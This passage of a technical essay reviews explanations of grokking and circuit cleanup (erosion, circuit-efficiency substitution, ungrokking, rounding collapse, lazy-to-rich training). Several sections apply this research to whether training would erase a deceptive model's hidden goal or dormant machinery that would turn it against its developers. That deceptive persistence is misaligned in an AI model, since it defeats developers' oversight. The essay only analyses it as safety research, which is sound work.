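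Before Nanda and colleagues published their analysis, Pope (2022) proposed in *Hypothesis* that circuits erode through more than weight decay alone. Pope calls a circuit general if it gives correct predictions for many training examples, whether or not it works on unseen ones. For instance, two attention heads might each store one training answer, or a single head might store both. Each example reinforces the circuits that handle it, so the shared head is reinforced twice as often. Between reinforcements, updates for other examples disturb the weights, much as learning a second task makes a network forget the first. Narrow circuits are easy to form but hard to keep, and general ones gradually replace them. Pope suspects that weight decay and random noise in training speed this up by degrading narrow circuits more than general ones.

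As evidence against a rival account, Pope pointed to a replication of the grokking experiments in which the loss on held-out examples began to fall at about step 13,000, while the lowest values of the training loss did not start to fall until about step 23,000. Whatever first made the network generalise therefore did not work by reducing the training loss. That fits a norm-driven drift at least as well as competition between circuits.

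The part of Pope's mechanism that involves forgetting doesn't easily explain cleanup in the clock network. Every update used all the training pairs, so no stored answer had to survive a stretch of updates for other examples, yet cleanup still happened. The mechanism could still explain this by the difference in total support. A stored answer helps with one training pair, or perhaps two if the network treats mirrored pairs alike, while the rule helps with all 3,830 or so.

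Rohin Shah, whose explanation of grokking Pope had criticised, agreed in a reply that training reinforces each stored answer only weakly. But Shah argued that if a memorising circuit already gave the right answers a probability near 1, there would be no gradient and the network would stop changing. He allowed that weight decay might be an exception, but added that even decay "often doesn't change circuits" when all other gradients are zero.

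Read literally, that contradicts "use it or lose it". Shah made the remark in passing and offered no experiment, but there is a sound point in it. Decoupled decay shrinks all weights in the same proportion. If nothing else changes the weights, circuits of equal depth weaken at the same rate, so their relative strengths and the answer with the highest logit stay the same. A circuit becomes weaker relative to the others only when the gradient strengthens them and not it. With cross-entropy that soon happens, because smaller logits raise the loss, which increases the gradient on whatever the training answers depend on. Over many half-lives an unused circuit should therefore fade. Over a short run, or with weak decay, Shah's description may be more accurate.

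Shah's own explanation was that memorisation leaves only tiny gradients, so the switch to the rule is slow even once it has begun. If so, raising the learning rate a hundredfold when grokking starts should speed up the switch to match. Tom Lieberum tested this on modular addition. A hundredfold increase ruined accuracy, but a tenfold one cut the switch from about 1,700 steps to about 150. In Pope's runs, a tenfold increase never brought held-out accuracy all the way up, though a fiftyfold one did. Lieberum found no increase that worked on permutations of five objects. Shah concluded that one cannot simply raise the learning rate once grokking starts.

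Even the successful runs could not have shown what drives the switch. The learning rate multiplies both the gradient and the weight decay, so raising it tenfold speeds up training and decay by the same factor.

### What the timing of cleanup implies

In the clock network, stored answers were still hurting test performance when circuit formation ended, at epoch 9,400. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the erosion view, in which training stopped maintaining the stored answers as soon as the network had fitted its training pairs, at about epoch 1,400. Weight decay would then have shrunk each weight that held them to a tenth of its size by epoch 3,700, and any stored answer that passed through two weight matrices to a hundredth. Interference that weak could hardly have spoiled the answer to an unseen pair once the rule had any strength.

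The training loss was therefore rebuilding the stored answers during this time. Nanda and colleagues did not measure how far the weights storing those answers shrank, but the decay rate lets us calculate how much the gradient must have replaced for a given amount of shrinkage. If the weights halved over the 8,000 epochs, the gradient was replacing about 91% of what decay removed, or about 71% if they fell to a tenth.

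Cross-entropy supported the stored answers because it rewards larger margins, and those answers still added to the margin on their own training pairs. Under AdamW, even a faint gradient could act on them. As the rule grew, it supplied more of the margin, and the loss rewarded the stored answers less.

A defender of the erosion view can accept all of this, because the view holds that training keeps what the loss supports, and the loss supported the stored answers until late in training. But that support ended because another circuit had taken over the work. The clock network's training never shows a memorising circuit losing its support without a replacement and then fading. The case that unused machinery fades therefore rests on the update rule and on models like Muşat's two-weight adder, and grokking does not strengthen it.

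Cleanup is a closer match for Lawsen's prediction, since it shows training replace a working part with a lower-norm one while the training answers stay the same. But the clock network could drop its stored answers because the rule had already formed as a separate circuit. A hidden goal would drift in the same way only if a lower-norm goal could form alongside it, or if it could change into one by small steps that each lowered the norm and left the behaviour in training intact. The reduction in norm might also be small if the network expresses the goal through concepts it needs for other tasks, since the goal would then have few weights of its own.

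## The case that a circuit is removed only when a cheaper one does the same job

In the clock network, the stored answers faded while the rule was replacing them as the source of the network's output. On the substitution view, this replacement caused the fading. Nanda and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in an appendix, as speculation. Varma and colleagues turned it into a formal model and used it to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. The model treats the network as a set of circuits, each of which needs a certain amount of weight to produce a given output.

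### Three ingredients

According to Varma and colleagues, a network groks when three conditions hold:

1. Two kinds of circuit fit the training data, one that generalises and one that memorises.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient, so it reaches the same training loss with a smaller parameter norm.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly, so the memorising circuit dominates at first.

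Each circuit's output stabilises where the benefit of larger logits balances weight decay, and a more efficient circuit stabilises at a larger output. Once the network has learned the rule, it can therefore lower its total loss by shifting weight norm from the stored answers to the rule, even though its training accuracy is already perfect.

To test whether these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. Both tables give the right answer on training inputs, but on unseen inputs the general table is right and the memorising table is confidently wrong. Training adjusts only how strongly each table contributes to the logits, using one weight per table. The memorising table needs twice the norm of the general one for the same output. To make the general table slow to learn, they wrote each weight as the product of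 two numbers, so that the gradient on one number is proportional to the other, and started one of the general table's numbers at 0.005 instead of 1.

The memorising table grew first. The general table started to grow noticeably at about step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising table. The test loss fell late, as in grokking. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss. When the general table needed twice the norm of the memorising one, it never grew and the test loss stayed high.

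The simulation shows that the three conditions can produce grokking, but slow learning is one of its assumptions. On AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research, Vikrant Varma tentatively suggested that learning is slow because a rule has several parts that are useless without each other, so each part gets little gradient until the others exist. Stored answers don't have this problem, because the network can learn each one independently.

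### Why stored answers get more expensive

The theory also has to explain why the rule should be more efficient. Suppose we train two networks with weight decay, one on 1,000 pairs and the other on the same pairs plus one more. On average, the second network can't be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would also have been a better solution for the original 1,000 pairs.

A network that uses the rule always answers a new training pair correctly, so it doesn't need to change and its efficiency stays the same. A network that stores answers nearly always gets the new pair wrong, so it needs additional norm to fit it. The norm required by the rule should therefore stay the same however large the training set is, while the norm required by stored answers should grow with every pair.

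For a very small training set, say fewer than five examples, memorising is presumably more efficient than building a rule. The two should be equally efficient at some larger size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Some tasks may have no such size, because when there are few possible inputs, it may be efficient to memorise even the complete table.

The critical size depends only on how the weight penalties of the two circuits compare, so it should not change with the strength of weight decay. Stronger decay should only make the network reach the same outcome sooner. This seems to conflict with the results for Nanda and colleagues' modulo-53 networks, which generalised only under stronger decay, unless the runs with weaker decay needed more time.

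### The theorem

The formal version of the argument is a theorem about a network whose logits are a weighted sum of the logits of several circuits. Circuit i has a weight wᵢ, which is never negative, and a cost Pᵢ, the parameter norm it needs when its weight is 1. Training chooses the weights to minimise

training loss + (α/2) × Σ (wᵢ^(1/κ) × Pᵢ)²,

where α is the strength of the decay. The exponent κ describes how output grows with the size of the parameters. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every parameter multiplies the output by 2^κ, so a circuit needs only w^(1/κ) times its original norm to produce w times its original output.

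The theorem assumes that all the circuits produce identical logits on every training input. Under ordinary weight decay, the weights that minimise the total then depend on κ:

- If κ is 2 or more, the winner takes all. Only the cheapest circuit has any weight.
- If κ is less than 2, every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

Varma and colleagues prove this for a more general penalty, whose exponent can be any positive number instead of 2, and for any differentiable training loss with a lower bound.

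The proof relies on the training loss depending only on the sum of the circuits' weights, so that moving weight from one circuit to another changes only the penalty. Adding a little weight to a circuit raises the penalty at a rate of (α/κ) × P² × w^(2/κ − 1). When κ is below 2, this rate is close to zero for a circuit with hardly any weight and rises as the weight grows. The penalty is therefore lowest when every circuit has some weight, divided so that the rate is the same for all of them. When κ is above 2, the rate falls as the weight grows, so the penalty is lowest when one circuit has all the weight. When κ is exactly 2, each circuit's rate is constant, and the circuit with the smallest P gets all the weight.

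Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, compared this to investment, where it makes sense to spread money over several projects if returns diminish and to put it all into the best one if returns increase.

### How much of the memorising circuit remains

In the simulation, κ was 1.2, the general circuit had a cost of 1 and the memorising circuit had a cost of 2. The exponent is then −2.4/0.8 = −3, so the circuits get weights proportional to 1⁻³ = 1 and 2⁻³ = 1/8 respectively. At the optimum, the memorising circuit keeps one eighth of the general circuit's weight, so training does not remove it completely even though a more efficient circuit covers exactly the same inputs.

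Giving all the weight to the rule instead of keeping this remnant would produce the same training outputs, but the penalty would be about 8% higher.

The remnant is also hard to detect from the network's outputs. Suppose the rule contributes 8 to the correct logit and the stored answers contribute 1. On an unseen pair, the stored answers would add 1 to the logit of a wrong answer. The network would still choose the right answer, with a probability of 96.3% compared with 96.4% without the stored answers. A network can therefore reach 100% test accuracy while its memorising circuit still works at reduced strength.

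How much remains depends heavily on κ. If the stored answers cost twice as much as the rule, the theorem gives these results:

| κ | Weight of the memorising circuit relative to the general one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 |
| 1.2 | 1/8 |
| 1.5 | 1/64 |
| 1.8 | 1/262,144 |
| 2 or more | 0 |

Nobody has measured κ for the clock network, and a real network may not have a single value. Varma and colleagues took the power law from simple layered networks and present the simulation as a check on the three conditions, not as a prediction about real networks. The theorem also describes coupled weight decay, while their experiments used AdamW, which decouples it. The exact fractions should not carry over to real networks, although the general preference for more efficient circuits may.

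In the interview with AXRP, Varma also predicted that if every circuit keeps some weight, some memorisation should remain even with a large training set. A grokked network should therefore do slightly better on its training data than on unseen data. Varma said that real networks do, but the paper does not include that comparison.

### Measuring the cost of each circuit

To test the claim about efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the 113-hour clock, with the same learning rate and standard weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used. They needed networks with only one kind of circuit. For memorisation, they gave the training pairs random answers, so there was no rule to learn. For the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the waves that the rule uses. They then varied the random starting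 weights, the decay strength and the dataset size, and recorded the correct logit and the parameter norm of every run.

Both predictions held. To reach a given logit, a memorising network needed a larger norm when it had more examples to store, while a network that used the rule needed about the same norm at every dataset size.

Efficiency also varied a lot with the random starting weights. It varied much more among memorising networks than among generalising ones, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the rule. Varma and colleagues suspect that many circuits of differing efficiency can carry out the same method, and that the starting weights determine which one a network learns. Circuits for the rule could differ in efficiency because they use different frequencies.

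Random answers are also harder to store than real ones, because the network can't use one stored answer for both 60 + 70 and 70 + 60. The experiment therefore probably overstates how hard it is for a network that groks to memorise answers. That would move the crossover, but it should not affect the trend, because even a network that reuses answers in this way has more to store as the dataset grows.

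In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) report the norms of whole networks across 293 training runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and a parity task. In the runs that grokked, the squared norm just after memorisation was 7.5 to 28.5 times the squared norm after grokking. Truong and colleagues also argue mathematically that delayed generalisation requires such a gap. On the parity task, the norm was larger at the end than after memorisation, and none of the 15 runs showed a delay.

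These ratios fit the claim that the rule needs less weight norm than memorisation, but they compare whole networks, not circuits that produce equal logits. A network that has just memorised its training data still has much of its random starting weight, so part of the fall in norm may come from losing weights that neither circuit used. The claim that grokking requires a gap in norm between the circuits is also disputed, because *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports modular arithmetic networks that grokked without weight decay while their norm rose.

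### Ungrokking

If relative efficiency decides which circuit survives, making memorisation more efficient than the rule should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was below the critical size, the network should drop the rule and memorise the answers, a reversal they called ungrokking.

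The modular addition experiments used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the table), with ten random starting points for each. Accuracy on the pairs outside the subset began at 100%. It fell almost to zero with the smallest subsets and ended in between with intermediate ones, while with larger subsets the network kept the rule. Accuracy on the subset stayed at 100% throughout.

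Accuracy fell sharply from high to low at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, and the curves almost coincided. Ungrokking also appeared on many of the nine other tasks that Varma and colleagues tried, including other modular operations and permutations. On most of them, the transition point again did not depend on weight decay.

Ungrokking is the best evidence for the substitution view because the rule was still in use and still correct when the network dropped it. The experimenters had only removed training data, so the rule gave the right answer for every remaining pair. The network dropped it once it could memorize those few pairs with smaller weights.

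The critical size did not change with the strength of weight decay. This also counts against a simple form of erosion, in which decay wears down whatever the loss supports too weakly, because stronger decay should then have destroyed the rule at subset sizes where weaker decay left it intact. Speaking from memory, Varma told AXRP that weaker decay made ungrokking slower, as the theory implies, but the paper does not show this.

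Several rival explanations of grokking have trouble explaining ungrokking. One is that a network generalises once it finds a good internal representation of the numbers, but the ungrokked networks already had that representation and lost it. Another is that training moves at random among the solutions that fit the training data until it finds the rule. This does not obviously explain why removing data should make a network lose the rule.

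Networks have long been known to forget old skills when they train on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Varma and colleagues describe ungrokking as a special case about which their theory makes sharper predictions: it happens without new examples, it begins abruptly at a certain dataset size, and the final accuracy does not depend on the strength of weight decay. But the theory does not predict that size, which they had to find by experiment.

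In ungrokking, training has to rebuild a memorising circuit in a network that already answers every training pair correctly. This is easier than building a rule, because each stored answer adds a little to the margin on its own, so the network can swap one solution for the other in many small steps. The prediction that a hidden goal would drift towards a simpler one depends on the same kind of gradual path. Ungrokking shows that such a path can exist even between two very different ways of computing an answer, but it doesn't show whether one exists between two goals.

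The experiment also shows that weight decay has no general tendency to favour good generalisation. In the model, the loss does not depend on how a circuit behaves on inputs outside the training set. Decay favoured the rule with 3,830 training pairs and stored answers with 390 because, in each case, the favoured circuit could fit the training pairs with smaller weights.

Networks can lose a rule in other ways. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay that generalised and then, after about ten million steps on the same dataset, stopped generalising. The theory of circuit efficiency does not predict this, since neither the data nor weight decay gave memorisation an advantage. Ungrokking shows that a more efficient substitute is enough to displace a working circuit, but not that a substitute is always necessary.

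### Semi-grokking

At the critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. The network should end up with one or the other if training keeps only one circuit, or with a mixture if both keep some weight. With a mixture, test accuracy should rise late but only partway, which Varma and colleagues called semi-grokking. The theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it, so it is a weaker test than ungrokking.

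Semi-grokking is also hard to produce. Grokking takes longer on smaller datasets, and the critical size is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. These sizes are slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, and they relied on random variation to make the two circuits equally efficient in a few runs. At least six of the 200 networks ended with clear semi-grokking, one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

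Varma and colleagues looked at one such run in detail, with 1,532 pairs. Test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped and accuracy rose to 100%. They suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the rule, which would mean that one general circuit replaced another. Much later the test loss rose again, and they don't know why.

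At the standard settings, a plateau of 10 million epochs lasts more than 14,000 half-lives of an unsupported weight. Throughout the plateau, the network kept stored answers that made it wrong on nearly half of the unseen pairs. The training loss must have been rebuilding those answers at every step, even though the network also had a version of the rule that covered the same training pairs.

A mixture of this kind fits a κ below 2. But the signal in the clock transformer passes through more than two weight matrices, which would suggest a κ above 2 and a single surviving circuit. The mismatch may come from the assumption that all circuits give identical outputs on the training data. Varma told AXRP that the rule's outputs are more confident on some pairs than on others, which is why test accuracy passes through intermediate values instead of jumping from 0 to 100%. If the rule is weak on certain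 training pairs, keeping the stored answers for those pairs can lower the total loss, even when concentrating weight in one circuit would otherwise reduce the weight penalty.

The measurements also point towards mixtures of the two circuits. In the ungrokking runs, the rule's contribution to the correct logit, relative to everything else's, rose steadily across six orders of magnitude as dataset size increased. The memorising share therefore shrank gradually instead of vanishing at one particular size. These numbers are approximate because they too come from subtracting the rule. Varma and colleagues warn that this overestimates the rule, because the two circuits produce similar logits on training pairs and the subtraction also removes some of the memorising circuit's contribution.

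### Machinery that is already in place

A network trained from scratch and a network that already has the rule can end up with different test accuracy on the same amount of data. One semi-grokking run reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 training pairs. Networks that started with the rule and then trained on a subset ended at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Keeping the rule at that accuracy thus took about half the data or less that a network needed to learn it.

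Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training influence which circuits the network learns. For a range of small datasets, they trained networks both from random weights and from weights that already contained the rule. The networks that started with the rule always ended with the lower training loss, which supports this conclusion because it means the others had reached a worse solution. Part of the advantage may come from a better circuit, since training on the full table probably builds a more efficient version of the rule than training on 2,000 pairs does.

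The theorem helps distinguish the possible explanations, although Varma and colleagues do not use it this way. If κ is below 2, the total loss in the model has only one minimum. Two networks with the same available circuits should then end up with the same mixture, whatever their starting point, and the asymmetry must come from a difference in the circuits themselves. If κ is above 2, putting the first bit of weight on an absent circuit raises the weight penalty far more than it lowers the training loss. A more efficient circuit that starts from nothing therefore cannot grow gradually, and the network can keep the less efficient one indefinitely, never reaching the best solution that the theorem identifies.

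*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) demonstrated this kind of trap in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network had three layers, 170 weights, no nonlinear units and two features to learn. Its L2 penalty has the same form as the one in the theorem with κ = 3. From random starting weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When it started from a solution that contained only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, although learning the second would have lowered its regularised loss. Starting from a solution with neither feature, it took more than 10,000 epochs.

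The network escaped only when the noise from training on small random batches pushed it over the barrier. The logarithm of the waiting time grew in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. The clock networks used all their training pairs for every update, so they had no such noise, and a barrier would have been harder for them to cross.

The trapped network in this experiment lacked something useful. A network that does not clean up an unneeded circuit also fails to move to a better solution, but Ersoy and Wiesner did not test whether such a circuit can persist in the same way.

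*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) repeated the setup of Varma and colleagues with transformers of different widths and found that wider ones generalised from less data. It attributes this to a smaller critical size in larger models. But it judged generalisation by accuracy on unseen pairs after training, and networks trained from scratch give different results from networks that start with the rule, so wider networks may simply be better at finding the rule. Ungrokking runs at several widths could distinguish the two explanations.

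On the substitution view, the asymmetry means that the existence of a more efficient circuit may not be enough for the old one to be removed. Training also has to be able to reach the more efficient circuit from the network's current weights.

### A circuit that does nothing in training

The theorem assumes that all the circuits give identical logits on the training data, so it does not cover a circuit that is idle there, meaning one that produces no output, except in the trivial case where every circuit is idle. Varma and colleagues do not discuss idle circuits, and the following extension of their model is an inference.

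Add to the rule and the stored answers a third circuit, with weight v and cost Q, that contributes zero to every logit on every training input. It might respond only to a times sign that never occurs. The total becomes

training loss(rule + stored answers) + penalty(rule + stored answers) + (α/2) × (v^(1/κ) × Q)².

The weight v appears only in the last term, because the circuit adds nothing on training inputs and the other penalties apply only to other circuits. That term is zero when v is zero and positive otherwise, so the best value of v is zero for every κ, every positive cost and every positive decay strength.

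The idle circuit is removed without a substitute. It would still be removed if the rule did not exist, or if no other circuit in the network could handle a times sign. It is also removed more completely than redundant circuits are. With κ at 1.2, stored answers keep an eighth of the rule's weight because they add to the margin on training pairs, while the idle circuit keeps none.

The model behind the substitution view thus gives the same result for idle circuits as the erosion view. The theorem describes how training divides weight among circuits that do the same job, but it doesn't imply that a circuit is removed only when a more efficient one replaces it. It implies only that, among circuits that affect the training outputs, an efficient replacement can displace a working circuit. Stored answers without a more efficient replacement are a separate problem, since deleting them raises the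 loss.

One of the networks trained by Varma and colleagues may show both kinds of removal. It had perfect training accuracy by step 200, when its parameter norm was at its highest. Between steps 200 and 1,500 the norm fell, even though the circuits for the rule and for the stored answers both grew stronger. Something else must have lowered the norm, and Varma and colleagues suggest that the network may have been shedding irrelevant parameters. The timing is plausible, because weight decay shrinks a weight with no gradient to about 27% of its size over 1,300 steps. Test loss did not begin to fall until step 3,500, so if this is what happened, the network lost its idle weights well before the rule began to replace the stored answers.

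This is a single run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, and they did not check which weights shrank. Either circuit could also have become more efficient by rearranging the weights it was using.

The result for idle circuits also depends on a simplification. In the model, each circuit has its own weights, and the circuits interact only when the network adds their logits. Varma told AXRP that this was "completely unrealistic". Varma said that much of a network's norm is in the same weights when it memorises and after it has generalised, far more than chance would produce. This is probably because some weights are large from the start and both circuits use them. Varma thought it closer to the truth to say that the circuits cannibalise each other than that one is simply turned down while the other is turned up.

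For redundant circuits, sharing weights may not matter much, since the model's predictions about ungrokking held up anyway. Sharing matters more for an idle circuit, because weight decay can drive v to zero only by shrinking weights that the rule does not use. Shrinking those may be enough to disable the idle circuit if its signal has to pass through them.

The deceptive model discussed in *Training Trace Priors* has machinery that would turn it against its developers. This machinery contributes nothing to the model's outputs in training, so in the extended model any weights that only this machinery uses go to zero. The machinery that makes the deceptive model behave well in training is used, and the theorem applies to it if an honest circuit with the same training outputs exists. Decay then favours whichever of the two takes less weight, honest or not, and if κ is below 2, the network keeps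 some of each.

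## The case that cleanup does not depend on weight decay

The erosion and substitution views both hold that weight decay removes the stored answers, though they differ over what else it would remove. Several groups have reported networks that grok without weight decay, in some cases while their weights were growing. If those networks also lose their stored answers, then ordinary optimisation can remove them, and neither view has the right cause.

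### Conflicting results

Nanda and colleagues found that their clock network did not grok without regularisation, but that dropout could replace weight decay. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, led to grokking in all three runs at a rate of 20% and in all three at 50%. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never led to grokking, although Pearce and colleagues had used one successfully on the parity task. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty concentrates computation in a few neurons, while the clock rule has to be spread over many.

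The division run of Power and colleagues, by contrast, generalised with no decay at all, though it took close to a million steps. The length of a run matters a great deal here. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained four-layer networks on addition modulo 97 with 20% of the pairs, using stochastic gradient descent for up to 400,000 steps:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay after memorisation (steps) | Decay × delay |
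|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 | 25 |

At a weight decay of 0.002, the networks could not even memorise the training data. Below that, the delay before grokking was roughly inversely proportional to the decay, as the theory of slow drift along the zero-loss set predicts. If that relationship holds, the networks with the weakest decay would need about 2.2 million steps to grok, more than five times as many as they were trained for, so their failure to grok is unsurprising.

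With no decay at all, the same relation predicts that a network never groks. Networks that do so anyway need another explanation.

### Rounding errors that stop training

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors. Suppose a clock network gives the right answer a logit of 22 and the other 112 answers 0. The loss is the logarithm of about 1.00000003. The usual 32-bit format keeps only about seven significant digits, so this number rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to exactly zero. The gradient on the correct logit is also zero, and the network stops learning from that example. They call this Softmax Collapse, after softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities.

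They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on arithmetic modulo 113, without weight decay. When the network trained on 40% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more pairs, it rose until the collapse began. Computing the loss with 64-bit numbers delayed the collapse, but the 40% run still failed to generalize.

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows linearly for positive logits, so a logit of 20 becomes 21 instead of about 485 million. With this function, which they call StableMax, the network grokked without weight decay on three standard tasks, including the clock with 40% of the pairs, while its weight norm rose substantially.

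StableMax also changes the training objective, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of rounding. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) provides a cleaner test by rearranging the arithmetic of the ordinary loss without changing its mathematical value. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without decay, test accuracy was the same with both versions until it reached 61%. The standard version then hit the rounding limit and fell to 23%, while the corrected version went on to 85%. In separate runs with a weight decay of 0.2, the corrected version reached 100%. Rounding therefore explains part of the low accuracy without decay, but decay appears to help even when the arithmetic is right.

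Rounding at 32 bits cannot explain why Nanda and colleagues' network failed to grok without weight decay, because, according to Barron and colleagues, the experiments on that network already used 64-bit numbers for the loss. The network may have reached the 64-bit limit, or it may have needed more time.

### Why the logits grow so large

Larger logits keep lowering the loss after training accuracy reaches 100%, and Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon mostly just scaled up the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the update and the direction that only scales the logits reached 0.9, where 1 means that the two directions are the same.

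They built an optimizer that removes this part of the gradient. If θ is the list of all the weights and g the gradient, it uses

g − (θ·g / θ·θ) × θ,

which is the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained this way without decay reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. It had no early stage of memorising without generalising, and so no stored answers to clean up later.

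Changing the input had a similar effect. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the 113 separate symbols with random 14-bit strings, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

On this account, weight decay matters mainly because it shrinks the weights along the direction in which the loss inflates them, and it need not favor one circuit over another. This explains the delay in generalization well, but it does not obviously explain ungrokking, since scaling up the logits would work equally well for the rule that the network drops.

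### Slingshots

Thilak and Littwin (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, had earlier observed that long training runs with adaptive optimizers such as Adam alternated between stable periods and sudden instability. The norm of the last layer's weights followed the same cycle, growing rapidly and then levelling off. Without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of these episodes, which they called slingshots.

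Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trace slingshots to the same rounding error. The sequence runs as follows:

1. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the logits of each example add up to zero. Whatever pushes the wrong answers down pushes the right one up by the same amount.
2. After the collapse, the push on the right answer is gone but the tiny pushes on the wrong ones remain. The last layer's weights therefore drift in a common direction.
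3. This drift changes the activity feeding into the last layer, which in turn strengthens the drift, and both grow exponentially.
4. Eventually the margin on some examples falls below the rounding limit and their gradient returns. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which by now is almost nothing, so it takes a step about 40 times larger than before. The loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

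Computing only the loss in 64-bit precision eliminated the spikes, as did forcing the logit gradients to sum to zero.

In a run on division modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy rose at each spike in the loss and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that each spike moves the network from its current solution to another, which may generalise better. They did not check which parts of the network survived a spike. There is no obvious reason why a spike that returns the loss to chance level would destroy the stored answers but leave the rule intact.

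The drop from 61% to 23% that Barron and colleagues observed was also a spike, but it destroyed generalisation. They attribute the difference to the network's design. When normalisation fixes the scale of the activations before the output layer, larger weights don't enlarge the logits, but they do make each update smaller relative to the weights. Each spike then acts like a cut in the learning rate. Without normalisation or weight decay, a single spike can do lasting damage.

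Rounding may or may not cause the much later loss of generalisation that *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes. Either way, a network trained without weight decay does not always move from memorising answers to using the rule. With weight decay, grokking does not require spikes, since many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked without them.

### Lazy and rich training

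Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained with squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, without weight decay or an adaptive optimizer. Squared-error loss rises as an output moves away from its target, including past it, so making the logits ever larger does not keep reducing it. A two-layer network also grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while its weight norm increased.

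Their explanation is that the network starts in a "lazy" regime. The layers before the last compute features, which are quantities extracted from the input, and these are random at first. If the weights are large, or if the experimenter multiplies the output by a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data. The network therefore fits the data with its random features, and the fit works poorly on new inputs. The fit is also not quite perfect, so a small gradient remains and slowly reshapes the features until they suit the task. This is the "rich" regime, and the network generalises only after this change.

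Kumar and colleagues worked this out in detail for a task where the answer is half the square of one particular weighted sum of D inputs. To generalise, a network with fixed random features needs a number of examples proportional to D², which means thousands for 100 inputs, while a network that can learn the relevant sum needs a number proportional to D. When the number of examples is between these two amounts, a network can generalise only after its features change, so a network that starts out lazy generalises late. When they increased the constant that multiplies the output, the delay grew, and when they made it small enough, grokking disappeared. Adjusting the same constant also removed grokking from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

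Two findings limit this account. Prieto and colleagues report that, in the squared-error setting, networks with more than one hidden layer do not generalise without regularisation. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured a network's features separately from its last layer and found that the features improved gradually from early on, while the last layer was fitted too closely to the training data before the jump in test accuracy. This looks more like a fast process running ahead of a slow one than a switch between two regimes.

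In this account, memorisation is a way of combining random features rather than a separate circuit, and the network stops relying on it as the features change. If any cleanup happens, it resembles the refinement that He and colleagues described, in which the same neurons that encoded the noise later encoded the rule.

### Learning from a network that has already grokked

*When Data Falls Short* is the most explicit challenge, since it rejects both weight decay and a falling weight norm as explanations of grokking. But the networks that support this claim were trained with knowledge distillation. The experiment first trained a transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked, then trained a second network on the same operations modulo 107, partly to match the first network's output probabilities.

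The second network generalised without decay from only 20% of the pairs when it had help from the first, and its norm rose. Without that help, it did not grok from 20% of the pairs in 30,000 steps, with or without decay. Trained from scratch on 30% of the pairs with Adam and no decay, it did not grok in 15,000 steps. The experiment shows that a network can learn a rule without decay when another network supplies information about it, which is a much weaker result than the paper claims. The first network's outputs may have selected for the rule, as decay does elsewhere.

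### Pressures that could add to decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, and they conclude that the explanation is incomplete but not incorrect. They suggest that at least one other effect also favours learning the rule over storing answers, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. Grokking would then slow down as weight decay weakens, but would not disappear.

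Their main candidate is implicit regularisation, a bias of the optimizer itself towards certain solutions. The logits of a simple network with L layers grow with the Lth power of its weight norm, so dividing the margin by the norm to the power L gives the margin the network would have at a fixed norm. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof that, for such networks, ordinary gradient descent keeps improving this ratio after training accuracy reaches 100%, even if the norm rises throughout.

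A rising norm therefore does not refute the efficiency account, because the network may be moving towards solutions that use their weights better while all the weights get larger. A rising norm does count against the narrower claim that generalisation requires the total norm to fall. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

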